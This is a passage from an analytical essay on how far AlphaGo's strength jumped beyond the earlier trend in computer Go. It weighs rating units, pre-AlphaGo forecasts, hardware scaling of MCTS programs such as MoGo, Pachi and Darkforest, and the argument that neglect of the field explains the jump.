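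The figure of 3,200 points seems to contain the same dating error as his first estimate. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 3,256 points above that of the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. Correcting the date increases the lead over the earlier trend, because the gain took about two years instead of five.

The deduction for match compute should cover only the computing power beyond ordinary hardware improvements, because the old trend already included those. Christiano made no deduction for training compute in either calculation, although it grew far more than match compute did. His ten-year figure therefore can't be attributed to a better method alone.

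When DeepMind rated the AlphaGo versions against each other, it included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to avoid inflated ratings. One likely cause of inflation is that a new version learns to exploit weaknesses in its predecessors that an unrelated opponent might not have. The human matches help calibrate the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, but the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero depends on games between AlphaGo versions. If a quarter of that gap were inflation, AlphaGo Zero's lead over the earlier trend would shrink by almost two years.

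### Is a stone the right unit?

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Elo is the obvious measure of strength in games, and that someone looking back could try other units until one made the jump look predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. The worry is reasonable, and Grace had made a similar point in 2013, writing that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other measure.

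Christiano gave two answers. By "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to the difference that one stone makes among amateurs, so he was already measuring in Elo. And the graph showing progress of one stone a year was older than AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it with hindsight. Yudkowsky accepted the first answer and moved on.

The jump is still hard to compare with the earlier trend, because Grace measured the trend mostly in ranks and DeepMind measured the jump in Elo. Comparing them requires a conversion rate, and Christiano said he did not totally believe DeepMind's figure of 230 Elo points per stone.

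DeepMind's own handicap games provide a check on AlphaGo Fan's Elo lead. The single-machine version gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, which amounted to three free moves under the rules DeepMind used, and still won 77% of the games. Winning 77% corresponds to about one stone beyond those three, so AlphaGo was about four stones stronger. Its Elo lead of 961 points implies nearly the same gap, 4.2 stones.

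Among the older programs, a difference of one grade seems to correspond to fewer Elo points. In the same tournament, GnuGo, ranked 5 kyu, had a rating of 431, while Crazy Stone, ranked ten grades higher, had 1,929, a difference of about 150 points per grade. If one stone a year meant 150 Elo points a year rather than Christiano's 200, AlphaGo Zero's lead over the mid-2015 programs would be about 19 years instead of 14.

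On the other hand, stones seem to be worth more Elo as players get stronger. The stronger the program, the more four handicap stones raised its rating: 458 points for Pachi, 525 for Zen and 597 for Crazy Stone. A poster in the chess forum thread *Go has fallen to computer domination?* guessed that one stone is worth about 300 points near Lee Sedol's level. If stones do gain value this way, programs would have needed a larger Elo gain each year to keep improving by a stone a year. At 300 points a year, AlphaGo Zero's lead over the earlier trend falls to about 9 years.

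Nobody can check this directly for the strongest versions, because DeepMind played no handicap games with AlphaGo Zero, as David Silver said in remarks quoted in the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* (2017). A user there called pookpooi made a rough conversion to KGS ranks:

| Program | Estimated KGS rank |
| --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 5 dan |
| AlphaGo Fan | 9 dan |
| AlphaGo Lee | 11 dan |
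| AlphaGo Master | 14 dan |
| AlphaGo Zero | 15 dan |

The gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero is 10 grades on this list, compared with 14 if each grade is worth 230 points. At one grade a year, AlphaGo Zero would be about 8 years ahead of the mid-2015 programs. The list is one person's guess, but Yudkowsky had a similar doubt. He was very surprised by Christiano's claim that AlphaGo Zero had gained 8 stones, because he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol if Lee received a nine-stone handicap.

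Measured in years, the jump also looks smaller than it would have in some other games, because Go programs had been improving so fast. Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. At that pace, gaining 3,256 points would take about 65 years.

### Were the older programs really 5 dan?

Yudkowsky also doubted the starting point of 5 dan amateur. He thought going from there to 9 dan professional in four years was a huge leap, and he wondered whether programs had earned their 5 dan ranks only under narrow conditions, such as particular time limits. Christiano did not answer this directly.

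The evidence mostly supports the ranks. Zen earned its rank in games against many different people on KGS, and Grace reported general agreement that such ranks were a good measure of strength. Zen's wins over Tromp and Takemiya in 2012 are also consistent with its rank.

The link between those ranks and DeepMind's ratings is looser. DeepMind listed the highest rank each program had reached on KGS, but the version that earned it may have differed from the one DeepMind tested. If the programs of 2012 were weaker than their ranks suggest, AlphaGo's jump was larger, by about a year of progress on the earlier trend for each dan. Yudkowsky's doubt would therefore put AlphaGo further ahead of the trend than Christiano estimated.

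### Which version, and from which year?

The calculations above all have the same form:

$$\text{trend lead} = \frac{R_1 - R_0}{g} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

$R_1$ and $t_1$ are the new program's rating and date, $R_0$ and $t_0$ are the old program's, and $g$ is the earlier pace in Elo points a year. The table uses Christiano's pace of 200 points a year and takes Crazy Stone as the old program at two dates, January 2012 (5 dan, with an estimated rating of 1,700) and mid-2015 (6 dan, with a rating of 1,929). The leads include the effects of match compute and any inflation in the ratings.

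| Version | Years ahead, starting from 2012 | Years ahead, starting from 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 6 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Master | 11 | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 12 | 14 |

The estimate of AlphaGo's lead over the earlier trend depends most on which version is used. The jump can be called modest based on AlphaGo Fan, but using AlphaGo Zero makes the lead at least twice as long. AlphaGo Zero is better for measuring everything DeepMind achieved, and AlphaGo Fan is better for measuring what outsiders saw in January 2016.

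Measuring from 2012 rather than 2015 changes the estimate of AlphaGo's lead over the trend by two to three years, entirely because progress slowed between those dates. Starting in 2012 assumes that programs should have kept gaining a stone a year, so some of AlphaGo's gain counts as catching up. Starting in 2015 measures its gain from the level programs had actually reached. Neither start year is clearly right, because nobody knows whether the slowdown would have lasted.

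The dates are also slightly uncertain. A poster in the same forum thread noticed that DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper before the May 2017 match against Ke Jie, so the program may have been ready months before October. That would add about half a year to its lead.

Subtracting two years for match compute and two for inflated ratings leaves AlphaGo Zero 8 to 10 years ahead of the earlier trend. Assuming that a year's progress is 150 rating points raises this estimate by about five years, while assuming 300 lowers it by about five. Christiano's final figure of ten years is therefore reasonable, but anything from about 5 to 15 years is hard to rule out.

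### What people had predicted

Forecasts made before AlphaGo also help show how early it arrived. The oldest were far too pessimistic. Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the New York Times suggested that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go, according to the blog post *Notch one more for computers*. In 2007, Hsu, of the Deep Blue team, predicted that it would take about ten years, which turned out to be right.

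After MoGo's nine-stone win over Myungwan Kim in 2008, Hearn calculated in *How long until a computer beats a pro* how long it would take for faster computers alone to bring a program level with Kim. One of MoGo's programmers had said that with twice the computing power, the program won 63% of its games against the original version, which is worth about half a stone. A full stone therefore needed four times the power, or about four years of normal hardware improvement. Kim thought he would have a hard game at eight stones, so Hearn's calculation gave another 32 years before a program could play him evenly. Hearn found this surprisingly long and thought ten years seemed intuitively more reasonable.

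Others extrapolated from the programs' progress. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, projected that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, one year later than he projected. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that if programs kept gaining about one dan a year, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

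Two forecasters could start from a similar trend and disagree by this much partly because nobody knew how far ahead the top professionals were. Zen beat Takemiya with four handicap stones in 2012, which suggests a gap of about four stones, although Takemiya was past his peak and computer-go.info advises caution about drawing conclusions from such matches. The Elo ratings suggest a much larger gap. *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans, which implies that the best humans were rated a little under 3,700 Elo, or about 8.5 stones above the programs of 2012. At one stone a year, a program would have closed a four-stone gap around 2016 and an 8.5-stone gap in 2020 or 2021.

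Coulom told Wired magazine in 2014 that a program might win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. At a conference in early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose research group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told another researcher that programs would play Go at a superhuman level within five years.

Ordinary Go players' forecasts were closer to Coulom's. In 2011, one player in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed that programs would surpass humans in maybe ten years. In 2012, another player, replying to Althofer in *Provocative Question*, thought it would take at least five. In June 2015, phillip1882 (2015) polled a Go forum in *when do you think computers 9 dan?* Of the 21 voters, 3 chose 2020, the earliest option, 8 chose 2025, and 10 chose 2030 or later. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui less than four months after the poll opened.

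### Why the forecasts are weak evidence

These forecasts don't come from a proper survey that asked a list of experts the same question. Some were about beating any professional and others about beating the best one, and a voter in the June 2015 poll pointed out that the meaning of 9 dan depends on the server. People have also tended to repeat the forecasts that suit their argument. Bowling's forecast was made public only after AlphaGo's win, by someone arguing that the result should not have been such a surprise.

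DeepMind also chose which forecasts to cite. Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away, and cited three publications. Two were from 2000 and 2002, so a decade had already passed. The third was the Wired article in which Coulom gave his hesitant "maybe".

The forecasters may also have assumed different levels of effort. Coulom could reasonably have expected work on Go to stay small-scale. Alex Champandard, a game AI specialist, recalled that at a meeting about a year before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. A forecast of ten years without such an effort is compatible with a forecast of five years with one.

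Expectations changed quickly after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. Just before the Lee Sedol match, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Professional players had been more doubtful in January. Myungwan Kim said that those who had studied the Fan Hui games generally agreed the program would need one or two handicap stones against Lee. They may well have been right about AlphaGo Fan, but by March DeepMind had improved the program by 595 Elo points, about three years of progress at the earlier pace.

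## What happened when only the money or only the method changed?

Before 2016, nobody got close to AlphaGo's strength by changing only the computers or only the method. MCTS programs gained perhaps two or three stones when their developers moved them from one computer to a large cluster. Small teams that added a neural network to MCTS roughly matched the best older programs, and one may have passed them by a stone.

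The table gives the main results for each combination.

| | Small team, modest computers | Large team or very large computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCTS without deep networks | Crazy Stone and Zen: 6 dan on KGS | MoGo on 800 cores: 2 to 3 dan by its opponent's estimate. Pachi on 64 machines: 3 dan on KGS |
| MCTS with deep networks | Darkforest: 5 dan on KGS. Zen19X: briefly 7 dan | AlphaGo Fan: 5–0 against a 2 dan professional |

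The effect of hardware is visible only when the same program runs on different machines. Reading across the top row is misleading because it makes large computers look harmful. MoGo and Pachi ran on big machines between 2008 and 2011, while Crazy Stone reached 6 dan in 2014 after years of further work.

### MoGo on a supercomputer

MoGo began in 2006 as a master's project at a university in Paris. *Supercomputer beats Go pro* (Audibert, Chaslot and colleagues, 2008) reports that by late 2008 it had four people working on it full-time and could use 10 to 25 nodes of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens. MoGo was well staffed for a Go program, and for matches it had more computing power than any rival.

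For the August 2008 game against Myungwan Kim, the Mogo Team used 25 nodes, or 800 cores, with a combined peak speed of nearly 15 trillion calculations a second. The developers had little time to adapt the program to the machine, which had been upgraded six days before the match.

MoGo won with nine handicap stones, by 1.5 points according to GameSpot's *Pro go player beaten by AI*. It had done worse in three fast games two days earlier, when Kim was the stronger player, according to a press release carried by Science 2.0. The technology blog The Technium (2008) reported that Kim afterwards judged the program to be about 2 or 3 dan. Six months later in Taiwan, MoGo beat Jun-Xun Zhou, a professional 9 dan, with seven stones, and Li-Chen Chien, a professional 1 dan, with six. ScienceBlog's *French software and Dutch national Supercomputer Huygens establish a new world record* (2009) called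 both handicaps records.

Later results soon weakened these wins as evidence for large machines. In 2012 Zen needed only four stones to beat Takemiya, and later that year it was running on about 30 cores. Single handicap games are noisy, but three years of programming seem to have added more strength than several hundred extra cores had.

### What extra computers added

MCTS is hard to spread over many machines because the program uses the results of earlier simulations to choose each new one. Machines working at the same time lack each other's latest results, so they repeat work or explore moves that another machine has already found to be bad. Sending every result to every machine would take too long, so on Huygens, MoGo's nodes exchanged only a summary of the most visited part of the tree, about three times a second.

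With a fast network this worked well in games between copies of MoGo. In Wegner and Teytaud (2008), in *Parallel algorithms*, a mailing-list exchange, Olivier Teytaud gave these full-board results for 32 machines:

| Opponent | Win rate for 32 machines |
| --- | --- |
| 1 machine | 95% |
| 4 machines | 73% |
| 8 machines | 63% |
| 16 machines | 63% |

A 95% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 515 Elo points, or roughly 100 for each doubling. But Teytaud also put MoGo at only 1 kyu to 1 dan on KGS when it ran on 64 four-core machines.

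Part of the explanation is that self-play exaggerates the benefit of extra computing. A program that searches further than an otherwise identical copy finds everything the copy finds and a bit more, while an opponent with a different design makes different mistakes. In *Pachi*, Baudiš and Gailly found that their program was 340 points stronger on 128 machines than on 2 when the two versions played each other, but only 200 points stronger, or 33 points per doubling of machines, when both played Fuego.

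Returns also fell as searches got longer, even without the problem of linking machines. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues had MoGo play full-board games against a copy with half as many simulations per move. The last column below shows their win rates converted into Elo.

| Simulations per move | Win rate for the longer search | Elo gain |
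| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

More simulations did not fix some mistakes. In a capturing race, which is common in Go, two groups surround each other and the side that captures first survives. Bourki and colleagues tested a position in which Black had already won such a race and needed to play elsewhere, which a beginner can see. MoGo always chose a good move with 1,000 simulations, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. The simulations misjudged the race, so running more of them reinforced the error. The developers added a separate program to solve capturing races, but MoGo still went wrong about half the time in this position.

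### Was there a ceiling?

Richard Segal of IBM ran similar tests to see whether Fuego would benefit from Blue Gene/P, an IBM supercomputer. Fuego played 1,000 games against itself at each setting, with one side getting twice as much time. Each doubling improved its play less than the one before. Segal fitted a curve to the results and estimated that Fuego on a 32-core machine was already within 500 Elo points of its maximum strength. He also guessed that Fuego was 200 to 300 points weaker than Zen. If both figures were right, unlimited computing power would have lifted Fuego at most 300 points above the Zen of 2011.

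In the same mailing-list discussion, Nick Wedd (2011) pointed out that shrinking gains do not prove there is a ceiling, because a quantity such as $\log(\log N)$ can grow ever more slowly and still grow without limit. Segal himself had written that his data might not distinguish a ceiling from extremely slow improvement. Another programmer, Don Dailey, objected that nobody had run thousands of games at a day per move, so all talk of a ceiling was anecdotal.

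Baudiš and Gailly's results support the doubters on this point. On a single machine, Pachi kept improving against Fuego up to 8 million playouts per move, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of playouts added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and about 50 at the top.

For someone deciding how much to spend, slow growth in playing strength is nearly the same as a ceiling. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated about 1,210 points above Crazy Stone. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 points, an MCTS program would need about 24 doublings to gain that much, or about 19 million times the computing power.

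A more realistic test is to ask what AlphaGo Fan's hardware budget would have bought for an older program. At the rental prices assumed earlier, its match computers cost about $300 an hour. The same sum would have rented 3,000 CPUs, which is 94 times as many as Crazy Stone had in DeepMind's tests. Pachi held a rank of 1 dan on KGS with 8 threads and 3 dan with 64 machines of 22 threads each, a gain of two grades for 176 times as many threads. At that rate Crazy Stone would have gained

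$$2 \times \frac{\ln 94}{\ln 176} \approx 1.8 \text{ stones}$$

AlphaGo Fan was 5.3 stones ahead, so the money would have closed about a third of the gap. Baudiš and Gailly's estimate is higher. They thought Pachi was about three stones stronger on 64 machines than on one, and at that rate Crazy Stone would gain 3.3 stones. However, their estimate seems to rest on games against Fuego, in which an extra handicap stone was worth only about 70 Elo points, while the KGS ranks come from games against people.

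Buying more computing power for the old method to use in matches would have helped, but it would not have produced AlphaGo Fan, so the simplest form of the investment explanation fails.

### Computing power and strength across many programs

Each experiment above used one program. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same relationship across the history of computer Go since 1990. They collected games between programs and people, worked out each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the handicap, and converted the ranks to Elo ratings. When records did not show what computer a program had used, they asked its developers.

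Across 104 data points for Go programs, ten times the computing power went with 246 more Elo points, based on a straight line fitted to strength against the logarithm of computing power. Variation in computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in strength. By the same study's calculation, the computing power used by Go programs had almost doubled every year.

Computing power was the only variable in the main analysis, so the result supports the investment explanation less strongly than it appears to. MoGo in 2008 was stronger than the programs of 2005 both because it used MCTS and because it ran on a supercomputer. AlphaGo had deep networks as well as far more processors than its predecessors. When methods and machines improve together, an analysis that includes only the machines attributes the gains from both to the machines.

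Thompson and colleagues' cost data show how closely money and method moved together. Spending on hardware for Go peaked in 2008, when MoGo's developers took the new search method to a supercomputer, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues describe computing's contribution as implicitly including the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

They give two reasons for reading the relationship as cause and effect. Engineers in these fields had run experiments showing that more computing improves results, and owners would not have paid for such expensive systems if it didn't. The experiments with Pachi and MoGo support the first reason, although they also show that the size of the effect varies a great deal. The second is weaker for Go, since MoGo's developers borrowed Huygens.

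Computing power left about half of the variation in Go programs' strength unexplained, whereas in chess the same kind of analysis accounted for 88% of it. The estimated gain from ten times the computing power was nearly identical, at 246 points in Go and 242 in chess. The typical error in Go was about 400 points, more than that gain. Some of the error is noise from estimating ranks from a few handicap games, but differences in method could explain much of the rest. The 246-point figure cannot be compared directly with AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, because Thompson and colleagues used a different rating scale from DeepMind's.

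### What MCTS achieved without much money

MCTS is the best example of a new method developed on ordinary budgets. Early tests of MoGo kept the number of simulations fixed, so they almost completely separate the effect of method from that of computing power. With 70,000 simulations per move and purely random playouts, MoGo won 46.9% of its games against GNU Go. Gelly, Wang and colleagues (*MoGo*) then made the playouts respond to patterns of stones around the previous move. The win rate rose to 65% in August 2006 and 81% in November, a total gain of about 270 Elo points. These tests were probably on a 9-by-9 board, so the gain may not be exactly the same on a full-size board.

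On the full-size board, David Fotland's new MCTS version of Many Faces of Go was five stones stronger than his old program, Enzenberger and Müller reported in 2009. One programmer had changed his method and gained about as many stones as separated AlphaGo Fan from Crazy Stone. Some of that gain may have come from newer computers. A stone tends to be worth more Elo points among stronger players, so AlphaGo Fan's jump was larger in Elo.

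Enzenberger and Müller wrote that MCTS had brought more progress in three years than the field had made in the previous two decades. Grace found that programs had improved by about a stone a year since the 1980s. These claims are hard to reconcile, because together they imply a gain of some twenty stones between 2006 and 2009. Grace's evidence for the 1980s was thin, and Enzenberger and Müller were developing an MCTS program themselves. Fotland's figure is consistent with a gain of five stones in about three years, which is somewhat faster than the long-run pace and would not mean that either side was badly wrong.

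Other contemporary claims did not separate the effects of method and money. David Doshay, the programmer who proposed the match with Kim, said that programs had improved by nine stones in a year and expected the next nine to come quickly. He was comparing earlier programs on ordinary machines with MoGo on 800 cores.

A cheap new method sped up progress in Go over two or three years, as several teams copied and improved it. Programs were still much weaker than professionals afterward. This effect was milder than the jump a new method would have to produce to explain AlphaGo, but it happened without a large company's involvement.

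### Darkforest

Facebook's Darkforest program came closest to testing AlphaGo's method on a small budget. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu did most of the work on it from May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). They could build on the two move-prediction papers of December 2014, but AlphaGo was still secret.

Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a 12-layer network to predict the next three moves of a game instead of only the next one. They report that training took about two weeks on four GPUs in one computer. That is about 56 GPU-days, compared with 1,450 for one round of training AlphaGo Fan, and would have cost around $1,300 at a dollar per GPU-hour.

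The network predicted the next move only about two percentage points more accurately than the DeepMind and Google team's 2014 network, but it played much better. Without search, the best version won 73% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move. The 2014 network had won 11%, and AlphaGo Fan's would win 85%. Two people with four GPUs came close to DeepMind in play without search.

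They also made fast progress against people. The first version, launched on KGS in August 2015, played the network's moves directly and earned a rank of about 1 kyu to 1 dan. A later version held 3 dan. Once Tian and Zhu added MCTS, the program held 5 dan, one grade below the best rank Crazy Stone and Zen had reached. In January 2016 it came third in a KGS tournament. It would have won the tournament if a fault in its time management had not made it lose a winning game against Zen.

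In games, the 5 dan version of Tian and Zhu's program ran on 44 GPUs and the tournament version on 64, while AlphaGo's single-machine version had only 8. A Facebook engineer also helped them by building the system that linked the machines. A smaller version on 4 GPUs won all 250 test games against Pachi, but Pachi was limited to 10,000 playouts per move, and the result does not translate into a KGS rank.

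Darkforest is therefore better described as a project with a tiny staff and cheap training than as one with few resources. In less than a year, it reached the level that the leading MCTS programs had taken most of a decade to reach. But it did not clearly surpass them, although the breakthrough explanation predicts that a small team with the new method should.

Supporters of the method explanation can reasonably reply that Darkforest had only part of the method, since it had a policy network but no value network. It would have been a much fairer test if Tian and Zhu had had DeepMind's training procedure in early 2015.

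Comparing Darkforest with DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo suggests that staff mattered. AlphaGo without its value network used roughly the same combination of methods as Darkforest, and on one machine it was about two stones stronger than Crazy Stone. Darkforest ranked about one grade below Crazy Stone while using more GPUs. That puts the two programs about three stones apart, although one estimate comes from games between programs and the other from games against people. Better playouts probably explain some of the gap. Tian and Zhu tried to copy AlphaGo's fast playout method after DeepMind published it, but it worked less well in their program than Pachi's hand-written rules.

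### Zen19X and Pachi with a network

Zen's developers were also experimenting with neural networks. In January 2016 a test version called Zen19X briefly held a rank of about 7 dan on KGS, a grade above any earlier program, reportedly because it used a neural network. A brief rank is weak evidence, since a program can rise for a while on a run of good results or before regular opponents learn its weaknesses.

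Zen19X fits the investment explanation fairly well. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan in March 2014, and at the long-run trend of one stone a year, programs would have reached almost 8 dan by January 2016. Zen19X's rank of 7 dan broke the slowdown of the previous few years but was no higher than that trend.

In a later version of Pachi, the benefit of a policy network depends on the computer. According to the project page, the program plays at about 2 dan on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, if it uses a network, but needs a fast desktop processor to reach the same rank without one. When the program runs many playouts, the network adds only about one stone. Pachi runs the network once per move, for the current position, whereas AlphaGo ran its network throughout the search. A program that used the network more fully would presumably have kept more of the gain on a large machine.

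The network came from Detlef Schmicker, who had posted an earlier one on a computer Go mailing list in April 2015, six months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. By then, individuals could build deep networks for Go.

### After DeepMind published its method

In March 2016, just after DeepMind's paper came out, the Japanese company Dwango began backing a new version of Zen called DeepZenGo. That November, DeepZenGo played three games without a handicap against Cho Chikun, then 60 and one of Japan's most successful professionals, and lost two. In a tournament in March 2017, DeepZenGo lost to two leading professionals and beat a third, Yuta Iyama.

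DeepZenGo differs from Darkforest and Zen19X because its developers already knew the method and knew that it worked. They did not have to work out how to train a value network or risk months on an approach that might have failed. With that knowledge, a small group with a company's support took the program from strong amateur to professional level in under a year. This is good evidence that the method could produce a large jump without a team as big as DeepMind's, but much weaker evidence of how long a small team would have taken to find the method.

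Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that the published papers on AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero contained enough detail for open-source projects to reproduce the results. Volunteers supplied computing power by running self-play games on their own machines. Facebook's ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength after nine days on 2,000 GPUs, which would cost about $430,000 at a dollar per GPU-hour. In 2019 KataGo, written mainly by one programmer, David Wu, surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or roughly $14,000 at the same price. The cost fell quickly once people knew what to build, helped by GPUs newer than those of 2015 and by Wu's improvements to the training method.

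### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Fan on different amounts of hardware. The ratings below, from the 2016 paper, are for games with a few seconds of thinking time per move. Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 in the same tests.

| Setup | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
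| Many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Shead calculated in *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used about 25 times as many processors as the single-machine version. The extra hardware added 250 Elo points, or a little over one stone. That is about 54 points per doubling, better than Pachi's 33 on a cluster, though DeepMind's figure may be inflated because it depends partly on games between versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo still had diminishing returns despite its deep networks, as the largest version used another 60% more hardware and gained only 28 points.

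The cluster therefore accounts for only about a fifth of AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone. With two GPUs, which a hobbyist could have bought, AlphaGo was 809 points ahead, or two-thirds of the full lead. It was much weaker with a single GPU, probably because it had to wait too long for the networks' output, but it still beat the older programs.

These figures are strong evidence that AlphaGo didn't win because it had a giant computer during the match. Okun reported that AlphaGo Master was far stronger than AlphaGo Lee while using about a tenth of the computation, which strengthens the case.

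Every version in the table used networks that DeepMind's full team had designed and trained, so these results are not evidence that AlphaGo was cheap to make. Cutting the match hardware to two GPUs does not reduce the staff time, failed experiments or training compute that went into those networks. The comparison shows that match compute mattered little by the time the program was finished, but it doesn't show how much of the other work a smaller team could have done.

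### The experiment nobody ran

No company gave a large, well-paid team several years to improve MCTS without deep networks. The MoGo project had four full-time staff and a supercomputer, but it used the supercomputer mainly for matches and demonstrations. IBM had two researchers on Fuego and, given Segal's results, little reason to use Blue Gene/P. Both cases tested how much large computers could help a program written by a few people, whereas most of the money spent on AlphaGo Fan went to people.

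With both networks switched off in DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo was far weaker than Crazy Stone, even though a large team had built it. This is not a clean test of money without the new method, because the team had designed the program around its networks and had no reason to tune it to play without them.

Extra staff could have found improvements. Baudiš and Gailly tuned more than 80 settings in Pachi, often with 5,000 test games per measurement, and at most one experiment in ten made the program stronger. A team with twenty people and a cluster could have run thousands of such experiments. If one experiment in ten had added 10 Elo points, 1,200 experiments would have been enough to match AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone.

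But gains did not add up that neatly. Two of Pachi's techniques for running on a cluster each added about 30 points when Baudiš and Gailly introduced them. After other improvements to the program, the two together added less than 10 points per doubling of computing power. A large team would probably have made MCTS a stone or two stronger before its returns shrank in the same way, though the record doesn't rule out a bigger gain.

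A fair trial of money alone is also hard to define. Twenty capable researchers working on Go in 2013 or 2014 would have read about the success of deep networks in image recognition, and some would have wanted to try one. Restricting them to MCTS would have tested that method with more funding, but not the full effect of the money, which also pays for researchers who may try new methods.

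## Does the neglect of Go explain the jump?

Neglect can account for all of AlphaGo's jump if one compares DeepMind's effort with that behind a single earlier program, but for only about a quarter of it if one compares it with the whole field's. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued for an explanation of this kind before the Lee Sedol match, and Christiano did so five years later in his debates with Yudkowsky.

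### Brundage's adjustments

Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* came out in February 2016, a month after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. He thought the win was impressive, but slightly less so in context. A program can get stronger without better algorithms if its developers use more computers, training data or people, so only the gain that remains after allowing for all three counts as algorithmic progress.

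He therefore wanted to keep several records instead of one. Crazy Stone showed what a small team could do with little computing power. AlphaGo showed what over a dozen of the best AI researchers could do with a huge amount of it, and hardly anyone had tried for that record before. On this view, subtracting Crazy Stone's rating from AlphaGo's compares records in two different categories.

For Atari video games, another DeepMind test problem, progress can be compared with and without a large increase in resources. In 2016 the best program's median score was about 150% of a professional game tester's. By the end of 2017 the record was 434%, but the program that set it, Ape-X, used far more computing power. The best program with resources like those of 2016 scored 223%, so only about a quarter of the gain came without a large increase in resources. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018)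 quotes Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher, as saying that comparing Ape-X with earlier programs was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". Nobody has such figures for Go, because no small team in 2015 had AlphaGo's full method.

Of Brundage's three adjustments, the one for data turned out to matter least. He noted that AlphaGo had learned from a large set of human games, and that nobody could say how much this helped until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind answered that question in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. Rival programmers could also download games from the same server, so the data gave DeepMind no special advantage.

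The adjustment for effort is harder to dismiss. Brundage wrote that the achievement would have been more significant if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari program to Go. Instead, DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people, some of them Go specialists, and we should expect such a team to make progress on almost any problem it picks.

With the same networks, AlphaGo Fan gained almost 1,000 Elo points between its weakest hardware setup and its largest, enough to go from amateur to professional level. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, better computers might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one leap, and that if it had started 10 or 20 years earlier, it would probably have failed. Neglect can therefore also enlarge a jump because computers keep getting faster while a problem is left alone, and whoever finally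 works on it seriously gets all of that improvement at once.

### Christiano's version, and what experts had said earlier

In the chat that he and his colleagues published, Christiano said a lot of progress was possible because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". He also thought it unsurprising that even a prototype beat the earlier programs, since DeepMind had put much more engineering into it than anyone had put into earlier ones.

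He reasons that in a field with many well-funded competitors, the leaders have already found most of the easy improvements, so a single new technique rarely improves the best result by much. It may transform a weaker project, but that only helps the project catch up. In Go, the leaders were one or two people with a few machines, and they still had easy improvements to make.

Some people who knew the field would have objected to the word "neglect". When Aja Huang announced the paper by Silver and colleagues on a computer Go mailing list in January 2016, Simon Lucas of the University of Essex replied that he was struggling to think of another "reasonably mature and strongly contested" AI challenge where a new system had improved so much on the old ones. Lucas and Christiano can both be right. Go had dozens of entrants and a decade of published research on MCTS, but almost none of the entrants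 had much money, and the leading programs together received only 3 to 10 person-years of work a year.

The closest thing to an advance prediction is Champandard's recollection, reported by Brundage, that game AI experts had expected a concerted effort by a company such as Google to speed up progress in Go. If he remembered correctly, the investment explanation predates AlphaGo's jump.

But the report is weak evidence, because it became public only after the Fan Hui match and Brundage does not give the experts' reasons. "Speed up" could also mean anything from a gain of one stone in strength to superhuman play. By early 2015 the experts may have read the two papers on predicting moves with deep networks. If so, they expected money to speed up a method that already looked promising, which is a weaker claim than saying money would have worked with any method.

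### Does progress fit the size of the team?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether a curve relating Go progress to spending would have predicted AlphaGo Zero. Christiano said the main thing needed was the exact shape of that curve, to work out what happens when a large team replaces a single programmer. He added that "most reasonable functional forms would be roughly right". He did not work through an example, so here are two, with rough numbers.

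Suppose the yearly gain in Elo, $g$, grows as a power of the number of people, $n$:

$$g = g_0\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{a}$$

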